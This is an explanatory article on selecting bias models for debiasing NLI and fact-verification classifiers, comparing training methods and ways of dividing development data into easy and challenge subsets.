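# Choosing debiasing models by splitting development data into easy and challenge subsets

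## Shortcuts, bias models and how a debiased classifier is trained

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not in the task the data represents. Text classifiers readily learn shortcuts, and a classifier that relies on one does well on test data from the same source and poorly on data from elsewhere. Many debiasing methods counter this with a second model, the bias model, which learns to predict the label from the shortcut and is used only during training. The classifier that developers keep and evaluate is the main model. In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to choose the bias model using development data, the labelled examples that developers hold back from training to compare models. They divide these examples into those the shortcut predicts correctly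 and those it predicts incorrectly, then keep the bias model whose main model does best on the second group.

### Shortcuts in two tasks

Much of the work on bias models for text uses two tasks that involve classifying pairs of texts. In natural language inference, a model takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). In fact verification, a model takes a claim and a piece of evidence and predicts whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither.

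The usual training set for inference is MNLI, introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). Its 433,000 sentence pairs cover ten genres of written and spoken English. Crowd workers read a line of existing text and wrote three sentences to go with it, one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. This procedure yields equal numbers of each label at low cost, but the habits workers fall into when writing many sentences also end up in the data.

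One such habit is negation, since adding "not" is the quickest way to write something incorrect. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example from SNLI, an older dataset that crowd workers produced in the same way. The premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, and the contradicting hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." They trained a simple word-counting classifier on hypotheses alone, and it got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI right, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. In the MNLI split used in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples combine entailment with a negation word, so a classifier that treats negation as a sign of contradiction loses little accuracy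 in training. It will also predict that "I love dogs" contradicts "I don't love cats", an example from He, Zha and Wang (2019), *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*.

A model that uses the word-overlap shortcut predicts entailment when nearly every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. This gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". The pair comes from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, who counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. Even the 261 are weak evidence against it, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can fit those 133 by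 learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

The standard dataset for fact verification is *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), which contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered them in six ways, including negation, and other annotators then checked them against Wikipedia. In trials, most annotators found it hard to negate a claim except by adding "not", so the team redesigned the interface to discourage this. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that the phrase "did not" still goes with the label "refutes" 83% of the time in the training data. They also trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify claims without any evidence, and it reached 61.7% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. Some of this accuracy could come from knowledge of the world, but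 when they replaced the pretrained word vectors in another claim-only classifier with random ones, its accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1%.

BERT is small by present standards, and other models may not learn the same shortcuts from the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) edited surface features out of MNLI examples while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten features they tested, and RoBERTa, a related model, relied on six, none of them tied to contradiction. Much larger models still make errors on negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent language models repeat their original answer under negation in 37–71% of cases, for instance answering "Madrid" when asked which city is not the capital of Spain. These errors show a failure to process negation,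 but they don't prove that the models use the MNLI shortcut.

### Test sets that remove a shortcut

In-distribution data is drawn the same way as the training data. For debiasing, out-of-distribution data is data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label as it did in training. Researchers have built such data by hand for both tasks.

HANS removes the word-overlap shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen generated its 30,000 examples from sentence templates in which the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise. Half the examples are entailments and half are not, so overlap does not predict the label. HANS has only two labels because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. When a three-label model is tested, both "neutral" and "contradiction" count as "non-entailment". The four models they tested, including BERT, were almost always right on the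 entailed half. On the other half, most accuracies were below 10%, while random guessing would score 50%. HANS does not test the negation shortcut because, as Zhao and colleagues note, it contains no examples with a negation word in the hypothesis.

FEVER-Symmetric removes the claim-only shortcut by pairing every claim with both supporting and refuting evidence. For example, one original pair has the claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" and evidence that he joined Plato's Academy there. Schuster and colleagues wrote a second claim, "Aristotle did not visit Athens", and made up evidence to support it. Swapping the evidence between the two claims produces two refuted pairs. Each claim then appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a model that reads only the claim can do no better than guess. They made 956 pairs from 239 originals and left out the "not enough information" label. BERT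 scored 86.2% on the supported and refuted pairs of the ordinary development data and 58.3% on the newly written pairs. A later version, which *ProoFVer* (2021) uses, has 708 development and 712 test pairs.

The same distinction exists within ordinary data, in different proportions. An example is easy if the shortcut predicts its label correctly, and a challenge example (called hard in some papers) if the shortcut predicts it wrongly. The bamboo-stick pair is easy for the negation shortcut, and the pair about dogs and cats is a challenge for it. Whether an example is easy or challenge depends on the shortcut and on the rule for deciding when the shortcut has predicted the label.

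### Training against a bias model

Gururangan and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that deleting easy examples from the training data is a good remedy for shortcuts. First, deletion can create new shortcuts. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses. Second, easy examples also teach things a model needs, such as that a dog is an animal. He and colleagues tested deletion as a baseline, and accuracy on the original test data dropped significantly. They attribute shortcuts to a feature's relation to the label rather than to the feature itself.

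Debiasing with a bias model keeps every example and changes how much the main model learns from each one. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, do this in two stages. They first train a bias model on inputs that contain the shortcut and little else; for HANS these are features describing the words that the premise and hypothesis share. Then they freeze the bias model and train the main model on the full input, computing the loss from a combination of the two models' predictions. Since the bias model already accounts for the shortcut, the main model gains little by learning it too. At test time they run the main model alone. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train both models at once and stop the bias model's loss from updating any parameters that the two share.

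All this assumes that somebody knows the shortcut or can guess it. In general, training data alone cannot reveal it, because two causal models can generate identical training data but differ in which feature will stay linked to the label (cited in *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi, 2026). Other methods supply the missing knowledge through group labels, which record each example's shortcut value, or through edits that change a suspected shortcut but not the label. A bias model supplies it through a restriction on the model's input or on how much it can learn.

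The most common way of combining the two models is the product of experts. For one example, let b be the bias model's probabilities over the labels and p the main model's. The combined prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

which amounts to multiplying the two probabilities label by label and dividing by the total, so that the results sum to one. Training minimises −log p̂ for the true label and updates only the main model (in the two-stage version).

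The gradient of this loss with respect to the main model's raw score is p̂ − 1 for the true label and, for any other label, that label's p̂. If the bias model puts nearly all its probability on the true label, p̂ is close to 1 there and close to 0 elsewhere, unless the main model is extremely confident in a wrong answer. The gradient is then close to zero, and the main model learns almost nothing from the example. If the bias model gives every label equal probability, it cancels out of the formula and training proceeds as usual. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, add the case that produces the debiasing. When the bias model is confident and wrong, the main model keeps receiving updates even after it classifies the example correctly, because it has to outweigh the bias model's mistake. They confirmed that MNLI contains many examples of all three kinds.

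Suppose the bias model gives three labels probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the main model gives them (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The products are 0.32, 0.03 and 0.03. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives a combined prediction of about (0.84, 0.08, 0.08).

If label 1 is correct, as the shortcut predicted, the loss falls from 0.92 (−ln 0.4) for the main model alone to 0.17 for the combination, and the upward push on label 1's score shrinks from 0.60 to 0.16. If label 2 is correct, the loss rises from 1.20 to 2.54. The upward push on label 2's score grows from 0.70 to 0.92, and the downward push on label 1's score grows from 0.40 to 0.84.

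There is a probabilistic argument for multiplying. If the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known, then the probability of a label given the whole input is proportional to its probability given the rest, times its probability given the shortcut, divided by the label's overall frequency. Fitting the product to the data should then push the main model towards the part that depends on the rest. Clark and colleagues drop the frequency term, which makes no difference when labels are balanced. They also show what happens when the independence fails, by adding two artificial tokens to MNLI hypotheses. The first usually matched the label, and the second marked the cases where the first was random. In those cases the main model learned to subtract the bias model's answer in advance, and gave the label indicated by the random token an average probability of 22.5%,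 below the 33% an unbiased model would give it. Their learned-mixin variant, which multiplies log b by a factor that the model learns for each example, brought the figure to 34.5%.

The product of experts helps on the real test sets, though the accuracy lost on other examples varies. Sanh and colleagues used a tiny version of BERT as their bias model, with 4 million parameters against the main model's 110 million, and gave it the full input without specifying any shortcut. Accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on the non-entailed half of HANS, but fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the entailed half and from 84.5% to 81.4% on MNLI. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a claim-only bias model and raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 56.5% to 66.3%, with no loss on the ordinary development data.

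### Other ways to use the bias model

Reweighting leaves the main model's predictions unchanged and multiplies its loss on each example by 1 − b, where b is now the probability that the bias model gives to the true label. In the example above, the weight is 0.2 when label 1 is true and 0.9 when label 2 is true. The weight never exceeds 1, so reweighting cannot increase an example's loss. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, who use the method as a baseline, found that it does poorly when the bias model gives the true label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, because the weights are then nearly equal.

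Debiased focal loss, from Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, raises the same weight to a power, (1 − b)^γ. They set γ to 2, which turns weights of 0.2 and 0.9 into 0.04 and 0.81, so examples the bias model solves have almost no effect on training. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary training.

Self-distillation changes an example's target instead of its weight. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) first train a teacher, with the same design as the main model, in the ordinary way. They then raise its probabilities to the power 1 − b, rescale them to sum to one, and train the main model to reproduce the result. When b is 0.8, a teacher's output of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) becomes roughly (0.47, 0.26, 0.26), so the main model still learns from easy examples but becomes less confident on them. In their experiments, accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1% while MNLI accuracy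 stayed at 84.3%.

### Too weak and too strong

All of these methods depend on the bias model b, which can fail in two ways. One is that b is too weak to pick up the shortcut. Its probabilities then stay near uniform where the shortcut applies, so the product of experts reduces to ordinary training and the main model learns the shortcut.

A bias model that is too strong also learns the real task. It then gives high probability to the true label on examples that don't involve the shortcut, so the training signal from those examples disappears too. This can happen even when the model's input is restricted because, as He, Zha and Wang observe, a bag of words still narrows down what a sentence could mean. Zhao and colleagues make both points in arguing against the custom of using one small fixed classifier for every shortcut, and they compare bias models of different sizes.

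Sanh, Wolf and colleagues showed how severe the second failure can be by varying the size of the bias model from 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. With the largest bias model, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailed half of HANS, 3% on the entailed half and 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing among three labels. It had reversed the overlap shortcut and answered "not entailed" to nearly everything in HANS. Someone who checked only the non-entailed half would have thought the debiasing had worked very well. Developers need a bias model strong enough to learn the shortcut but too limited to learn much else, and they usually have no test set like HANS to check the result.

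## Why ordinary development accuracy cannot choose the bias model

The obvious way to choose a bias model is to train a main model with each candidate and keep the one that scores highest on the development data. This goes wrong because most development examples are easy. If a is the share of easy examples, then

overall accuracy = a · (easy accuracy) + (1 − a) · (challenge accuracy)

Suppose a is 0.9, so 90% of the development examples are easy. A main model that gains nine points on challenge examples and loses one point on easy ones has the same overall accuracy as before, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. In general, offsetting each point lost on easy examples requires a gain of a/(1 − a) points on challenge examples. Debiasing usually lowers accuracy on easy examples because it weakens what the main model learns from them. A model that uses only the shortcut would score 90% here and beat a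 model that ignores the shortcut and gets 88% of both kinds right.

### How much the easy examples dominate

The share of easy examples, a, depends on the shortcut. Utama and colleagues found that word overlap alone solves almost 80% of the training examples in Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. At that share, a one-point loss on easy examples cancels a gain of about four points on challenge examples. The imbalance is smaller for the hypothesis-only shortcut in MNLI. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained a RoBERTa model on hypotheses alone, and it classified 60.4% of the development examples correctly. At that share, the same loss cancels a gain of about 1.5 points.

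Ordinary development accuracy is much less useful for choosing the bias model when the shortcut applies to few examples, because then most of the data is neither easy nor challenge and the formula needs a third term. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found 261 counterexamples to the overlap shortcut among MNLI's 392,702 training examples, or 0.07%. If the development data has the same proportion, a model that went from getting every counterexample wrong to getting every one right would gain less than 0.1 percentage points in accuracy. Retraining the same model with a different random seed often changes its accuracy by more than that.

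Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report results for BERT on SNLI that illustrate the formula. Their challenge subset is the third of the test set that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so a is about 0.67, and the easy accuracy can be calculated from the overall and challenge accuracies.

| Training method | Easy accuracy (calculated) | Challenge accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
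| Ordinary training | 95.5% | 80.5% | 90.5% |
| Product of experts | 94.0% | 82.2% | 90.1% |
| Debiased focal loss | 92.8% | 83.0% | 89.6% |

The three methods rank in the opposite order on overall accuracy and challenge accuracy. Debiased focal loss gains 2.5 points on challenge examples but loses 2.7 on easy ones. It comes last overall because there are twice as many easy examples.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared six bias models for the overlap shortcut. Training without a bias model gave the highest accuracy on MNLI's ordinary development data (83.8%), and the bias model that did best on challenge examples gave the lowest (80.0%).

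Overall accuracy and challenge accuracy don't always conflict. On MNLI's "mismatched" development data, which comes from genres that are not in the training set, both of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' methods improved BERT's challenge accuracy and raised its overall accuracy from 84.53% to 84.85%. Overall accuracy would have favoured debiasing but could not have been used to choose between the two methods, which scored the same.

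Researchers also often use development data to decide when to stop training, and the same problem appears there. Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022), in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, trained BERT on MNLI without debiasing and kept the version with the lowest loss on the mismatched development data. It scored 52.2% on HANS, barely better than guessing. When they trained for longer, the HANS score was 64.8%, while MNLI accuracy was nearly the same (83.8% and 84.1%). The difference of more than 12 points on HANS is larger than the gain most debiasing methods report.

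A likely reason is that BERT fits the examples that follow the shortcut before it fits the exceptions, which *Curriculum Debiasing* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found by tracking the model during training. A stopping rule that depends mostly on easy examples can therefore end training before the model has learned the exceptions.

### Tuning on the test set

Many debiasing methods have a setting that controls how strongly they debias. Researchers who distrusted ordinary development accuracy had few other ways to choose this setting. HANS, for instance, has no development set.

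Clark and colleagues had this problem with their learned-mixin method. The factor it learns for each example can fall to zero, which switches the bias model off, and the main model then learns the shortcut itself. To prevent this, they added a penalty whose weight must be tuned. They write that a development set with a related but different shift would be plausible for tuning it, but none of their datasets had one. They followed earlier work on visual question answering and chose the weight on the test set, which they call "an important caveat". Even with this tuning, the penalty only raised the HANS score from 64.0% to 66.2%, while simple reweighting, which has no such weight, reached 69.2%.

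Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues at first fixed the power γ in their debiased focal loss at 2. To make a fair comparison with Clark and colleagues' tuned method, they then tried 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and picked the value with the best HANS score, γ = 3. This raised the HANS score from 69.26% to 71.95%. Ordinary training scored 61.88%, so more than a quarter of the final gain came from tuning on HANS, the test set. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.51% with ordinary training to 83.95% with γ = 2 and 82.76% with γ = 3. A developer choosing among these three by MNLI accuracy would therefore have chosen ordinary training, which does no debiasing.

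Utama and colleagues refused to tune on the test set and left the weight of Clark and colleagues' penalty at its default, 0.03 for MNLI. This is sounder practice, but it makes the comparison harder to interpret. On fact verification, the learned-mixin model lost 2.7 points on the ordinary development data and gained only 0.5 on the second version of FEVER-Symmetric, and there is no way to know whether the method or the weight caused this. Utama and colleagues count the lack of such a setting as an advantage of their own method, self-distillation, but it still depends on a bias model that somebody has to choose.

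Rajič and colleagues studied the original focal loss, which has no bias model and gives less weight to examples the main model already gets right. To compare it with published methods, they followed earlier papers and chose γ on HANS. They suggest that future work could validate only on hard examples, which is close to what Zhao and colleagues do. Rajič and colleagues' results show that the choice of hard examples matters. In the runs with early stopping, accuracy was highest at γ = 5 on HANS, which tests word overlap, but at γ = 0 on the MNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong.

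### A selection rule as part of the method

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The paper studies image classifiers that learn from several datasets, or domains, and must then handle a new one. In the paper's view, choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, so it requires an assumption about how the test data relates to the training data. If papers leave out the rule, readers may credit an algorithm with an improvement that came from tuning. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training, carefully implemented with a modern network and data augmentation, beat the best published results on four benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.0 points on average.

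One of three common rules for model selection is to pool held-out data from the training domains and choose the model with the highest accuracy on it, which assumes that the test data will look similar. Choosing by ordinary development accuracy follows this rule, but people debias models because they believe the assumption is false.

Another option is to leave out one training domain at a time and average the accuracies on the held-out domains. This suits cases where the new domain differs from the training domains in roughly the way they differ from each other. It is unlikely to help with MNLI, because crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for every genre under the same instructions and the shortcuts appear in all of them. Rajič and colleagues used the mismatched genres for early stopping because they hoped the shift would make those genres more informative, but still got 52.2% on HANS.

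The remaining rule is to choose on data from the test domain, which they call oracle selection. They don't consider it a valid way to benchmark, because anyone with unlimited access to such data could train on it. They ask researchers to label oracle results as such, limit access to the test data, and not compare these results with baselines tuned in other ways. In their own experiments, each algorithm gets 20 tries and no early stopping. The HANS scores that Clark and colleagues and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues obtained by tuning are oracle results, and both papers disclose this.

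Debiasing methods can select models by challenge accuracy. This assumes that a model that handles the exceptions to a shortcut in ordinary data will also handle them in data where they are common.

One experiment seems to show that the selection data hardly matters. Liu and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI and chose the model using three kinds of development data: MNLI's own, a mixture of MNLI's and other datasets', and, for each test set separately, that test set's own (the oracle).

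| Test set | MNLI development data | Mixture | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 75.4 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| SICK | 54.2 | 54.3 | 55.2 |
| SciTail | 66.1 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| DNLI | 54.2 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| ANLI | 27.7 | 27.4 | 28.0 |
| SNLI | 80.0 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 83.4 | 83.5 |

The largest difference is 2.5 points, on DNLI, a collection of inference examples converted from other language tasks. Liu and colleagues concluded that MNLI's own data was good enough for their purposes, partly because oracle selection was impractical to run for every experiment. But the model was not debiased, so the candidates did not differ in how strongly they suppressed a shortcut. The comparison also leaves out HANS, where the choice of stopping point alone made a 12-point difference in Rajič and colleagues' experiments.

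### Recent practice

Papers from 2025 and 2026 have not settled this question. Lee and colleagues use a bias model to separate easy examples from the rest, then train the main model mostly on the easy ones at first and add more of the others as training goes on. They save the main model after every epoch and report the version with the highest ordinary accuracy, noting that this may understate how well their models could do on HANS. They say only that they chose the method's two other settings "empirically", and they list the lack of out-of-distribution validation data as a limitation.

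Their results show that ordinary accuracy can be a poor guide to choosing such settings. One of the two settings controls how the method samples training examples. The main model scores 83.4% on MNLI whether this setting is 0.2 or 0.9, but its HANS score is 66.0% at 0.2 and 51.6% at 0.9. Choosing the value with the highest MNLI accuracy would give 0.7, which scores 62.3% on HANS. This avoids the worst values but misses the best one, which scores 69.4% on HANS and has the lowest MNLI accuracy.

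They also compared bias models directly, with these results:

| Bias model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 53.2 | 88.0 | 34.3 |
| BERT-small | 83.6 | 60.6 | 88.2 | 39.1 |
| BERT-tiny | 84.3 | 58.2 | 91.1 | 41.5 |

On MNLI, ordinary accuracy is indistinguishable between using BERT-small as the bias model and using no bias model, but the two differ by 7.4 points on HANS. Ordinary accuracy is higher with BERT-tiny than with BERT-small, while HANS accuracy is 2.4 points higher with BERT-small, a small difference given how much HANS results vary between repeated runs. On QQP, BERT-tiny gives the best results on both ordinary accuracy and PAWS, a QQP test set in which the paired questions share most of their words.

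Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, hide the words that a model relies on most and penalise the main model if its prediction changes. They hide three words per example and weight the penalty at 1.5 for MNLI and QQP and 3 for FEVER, but don't explain these choices. They tune the model and report its ordinary accuracy on the same FEVER development set, so the reported accuracy may be somewhat too high.

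The choice of score can also change which debiasing method looks best. When Ravuru and Srivastava compared several methods on BERT in 2026, a variant of the product of experts did best on HANS, at 65.0%, 12.6 points above ordinary training, but a different method had the best accuracy on MNLI.

### What "without out-of-distribution labels" means

Zhao and colleagues' procedure chooses a bias model without any examples, labelled or unlabelled, from HANS or FEVER-Symmetric. Like ordinary accuracy, it requires labelled development data, because whether an example belongs to the challenge subset depends on its true label. Unlike ordinary selection, the procedure counts only part of that data.

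The method also requires knowing the shortcut. For MNLI, someone has to name a pattern, such as negation or word overlap. A program can then find the examples that break it without manual annotation, whereas much of the work on images relies on group labels for selection. No such word rule is available for fact verification, so Zhao and colleagues run a trained model on the claim alone and collect the development examples it gets wrong. They still had to know that the claim was the part of the input to test.

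This knowledge is information about the out-of-distribution data, even though it includes no examples. A developer who picks word overlap as the shortcut is predicting that overlap will stop being reliable wherever the model is used. Researchers who report results on HANS know that this prediction is true there, because its creators designed it to make overlap unreliable. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that in real applications such knowledge "might be very hard" to get.

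Zhao and colleagues take their challenge examples from the development "or test" set. If a developer uses the same examples to choose the bias model and to compute the final score, that score is also an oracle result. A valid estimate requires keeping some challenge examples out of the selection.

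## How development data is divided into easy and challenge examples

Researchers divide development data using a splitting model, a rule or trained classifier that approximates the shortcut. They compare its predictions with the recorded labels to separate easy examples from challenge examples. When they can name the shortcut, they either write a rule or use a classifier that is given only part of the input. These two methods can produce very different challenge subsets from the same data, and both also select examples that have little to do with the shortcut.

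### Dividing by rule

A rule pairs a feature that a program can detect with the label that usually goes with it in the training data. Zhao and colleagues use three rules for MNLI. Two predict entailment based on word overlap, one when every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise and the other when the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. The third predicts contradiction when the hypothesis contains a negation word.

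The program sets aside every example that lacks the feature and sorts the rest by label:

- **Easy:** the example has the feature and the label that the rule predicts.
- **Challenge:** the example has the feature and any other label.

Examples without a given feature fall in neither subset for that feature. The premise "The guests did not eat the soup because it was cold" entails the hypothesis "The guests did not eat the soup". This pair is easy for word overlap, since the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, but it is a challenge for negation. The premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care" is a challenge for word overlap. It falls in neither subset for negation because the hypothesis has no negation word.

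A hand-written rule needs no training, and anyone can check why it put an example in the easy or challenge subset. But it detects only the pattern it was written for, and it may yield very few challenge examples. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted the counterexamples to the overlap shortcut in MNLI's training data. At the rate they found, a development set of about 9,800 examples would contain six or seven.

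A rule also leaves one label out of the challenge subset. The overlap challenge subset contains no entailments, so a main model that has reversed the shortcut, like the one Sanh and colleagues produced with their largest bias model, loses no accuracy there as a result. The errors caused by the reversal would show up only on the easy subset.

### Dividing by partial input

Gururangan and colleagues split the test data using their word-counting classifier rather than a list of suspicious words. They called the examples the classifier got right "easy" and the rest "hard". The hard sets contain roughly 33% of the SNLI test data and 47% of the MNLI test data.

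MNLI's test labels are not public, so researchers had to submit predictions to an online system to get a score on its hard test sets. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues avoided this by repeating the procedure on MNLI's two development sets, with fastText, a simple and fast text classifier, as the splitting model. They used the resulting hard sets to evaluate debiased models, but the sets could also be used to choose between those models.

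A hypothesis-only classifier covers every cue in the hypothesis at once, including cues that nobody has listed. It cannot detect shortcuts such as word overlap, which require comparing the two texts. It also has no equivalent of the rule's "neither" category, so an example with no cue is still placed in the easy or challenge subset, depending on a guess.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the hypothesis gives the label away in a share c of the examples, and the classifier guesses among three labels on the others. Then

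accuracy = c + (1 − c)/3

The word-counting classifier's 53% accuracy on MNLI gives c ≈ 0.30. The other 23 or so percentage points of accuracy come from lucky guesses, which would make up about 44% of MNLI's easy subset. The challenge subset would consist entirely of wrong guesses on examples whose hypotheses contain no cue that could mislead a main model. The real challenge subset includes misleading cues, such as the "don't" in the pair about dogs and cats, but we can't tell how many from the classifier's errors alone.

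The division also changes with the splitting model. Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *PECO*, trained RoBERTa-large on hypotheses alone and reached 71.6% accuracy on SNLI and about 60% on MNLI. Using that model would reduce MNLI's challenge share from 47% to 40%. Some of the examples that a word-counting classifier gets wrong evidently contain cues that a better classifier can use.

### Masking the input of a full model

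Zhao and colleagues divide FEVER in a way that looks similar but is different. They train a BERT on complete pairs of claim and evidence, then run it on the claims alone and on the evidence alone.

A classifier trained only on claims learns to predict labels from whatever cues the claims contain. A model trained on complete pairs has not been trained to do this, and a claim without evidence is unlike anything in its training data. It might, for example, answer "not enough information" by default, which would make every example with that label easy regardless of the claim's content. The argument for masking the evidence is that it shows which cues the full model has learned. A claim-only classifier may find cues that the full model ignores, and debiasing does not need to remove those.

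Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that masking separates the data only weakly. A main model trained without any bias model scored 86.1% on the whole FEVER development set, 82.5% on the claim-only challenge subset and 88.1% on the evidence-only challenge subset. The last score is higher than the model's overall accuracy, so the evidence-only challenge examples can hardly have been misleading it. With the overlap rule on MNLI, by contrast, accuracy dropped from 83.8% to 28.6%.

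Benchmarks that combine questions with images or video offer a more direct comparison, because hiding the image is much like hiding the evidence. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Qwen2-7B only the text of multiple-choice questions. They tested it first without extra training, then after training it on the text of other questions from the same benchmark. The scores are the average probability the model gave to the correct option.

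| Benchmark | Without training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial reasoning from video) | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU (expert knowledge) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

Without training, scores on VSI-Bench and MMStar are both close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the two benchmarks look equally safe from shortcuts. With training, the model learns patterns specific to VSI-Bench, such as the answer to more than half of the counting questions being "2". Training does not improve the score on MMMU, yet GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from pretraining. Testing an existing model on partial input therefore measures the effect of its prior knowledge, while training a splitting model on partial input measures how well patterns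 in the dataset predict the answers.

### Keeping the splitting model away from the examples it divides

A classifier can memorise its training examples. If it then divides those same examples, a correct prediction may come from memory rather than from the shortcut. Reif and Schwartz (2023) faced this problem in *Fighting Bias with Bias* because they wanted to divide the training data as well as the test data. They note that a partial-input model is likely to fit its own training examples so well that almost all of them would count as easy. The challenge subset would contain only the few it could not memorise.

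Training the splitting model on the training data and dividing the development data avoids the problem, and this is what Gururangan and colleagues and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues do. When there is no separate training data, or when the training data is what needs dividing, cross-validation achieves the same thing:

1. Divide the examples at random into k parts, usually five.
2. Train the splitting model on all the parts but one, and record its predictions on the part left out.
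3. Repeat until each part has been left out once.

Every example then has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. Brown and colleagues use this method because most multimodal benchmarks come without training data. It takes little compute, about 36 minutes on one GPU for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench.

Dividing the data at random can put related examples in different parts. Several VSI-Bench questions can concern the same scene, so a model may learn about a scene from one question and use that to answer another. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in the same part, the score of a simpler splitting model, a random forest, fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. MNLI similarly has three hypotheses written for each premise, so it would make sense to keep those three in the same part.

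Answers can also leak through the features given to the splitting model. For a question about an object's size, a feature can use the average size of such objects in the other parts, but not a value looked up using the question's own answer. Brown and colleagues suggest checking that shuffling the labels in the part left out does not change any of its features.

Reif and Schwartz solved the memorisation problem differently. They recorded the probability that the partial-input model gave to the true label after each pass through the training data, averaged these probabilities, and labelled the examples with the lowest averages "anti-biased". An example that the model memorises only late in training still gets a low average. The researcher chooses how many examples to take, and Reif and Schwartz took 21% of the MNLI training set. This is less than half the share that Gururangan and colleagues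 classed as hard, which shows how much the size of a challenge subset can depend on such choices.

The division allows a harder test, in which models are trained only on the "biased" examples and tested on the anti-biased ones. RoBERTa-large scored 79.7% on the anti-biased test examples when trained on all of MNLI, but 68.2% when trained only on the biased examples. Training on a random sample the same size as the biased subset gave 79.7% again, so the drop came from which examples were missing rather than from the smaller training set.

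The researchers also tried two divisions that do not require a named shortcut. One was based on clustering similar examples. When all the anti-biased training examples in this division were missing, debiasing raised accuracy on MNLI's anti-biased test examples only from 50.5% to 50.7%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training on the full data. Restoring a fifth of those training examples recovered about half of the lost accuracy. A debiasing method that gives less weight to easy examples needs some challenge examples to learn from.

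### The Easy and Challenge sets of ARC

*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced ARC, a benchmark with a similar division, in the same year as Gururangan and colleagues' paper. ARC contains 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school tests. Clark and colleagues were concerned that simple methods could answer so many test questions that progress on the rest would be hard to see.

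The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) uses two solvers as splitting models. A retrieval solver sends the question with each answer option to a search engine and picks the option whose best matching sentence scores highest. A co-occurrence solver picks the option whose words appear near the question's words more often than chance would predict. A question belongs to the Challenge Set if both solvers get it wrong, and to the Easy Set otherwise. The Challenge Set has 2,590 questions, 299 of them in the development data.

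The question of what a barometer measures is easy because the web contains sentences such as "Air pressure is measured with a barometer." A challenge question asks which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but no sentence in the collection states this, and "mineral" occurs unusually often with the wrong options "mass" and "hardness".

Requiring both solvers to fail means that fewer questions enter the Challenge Set because of one unlucky guess, but more enter the Easy Set because of a lucky one. If two solvers guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 44% of the questions.

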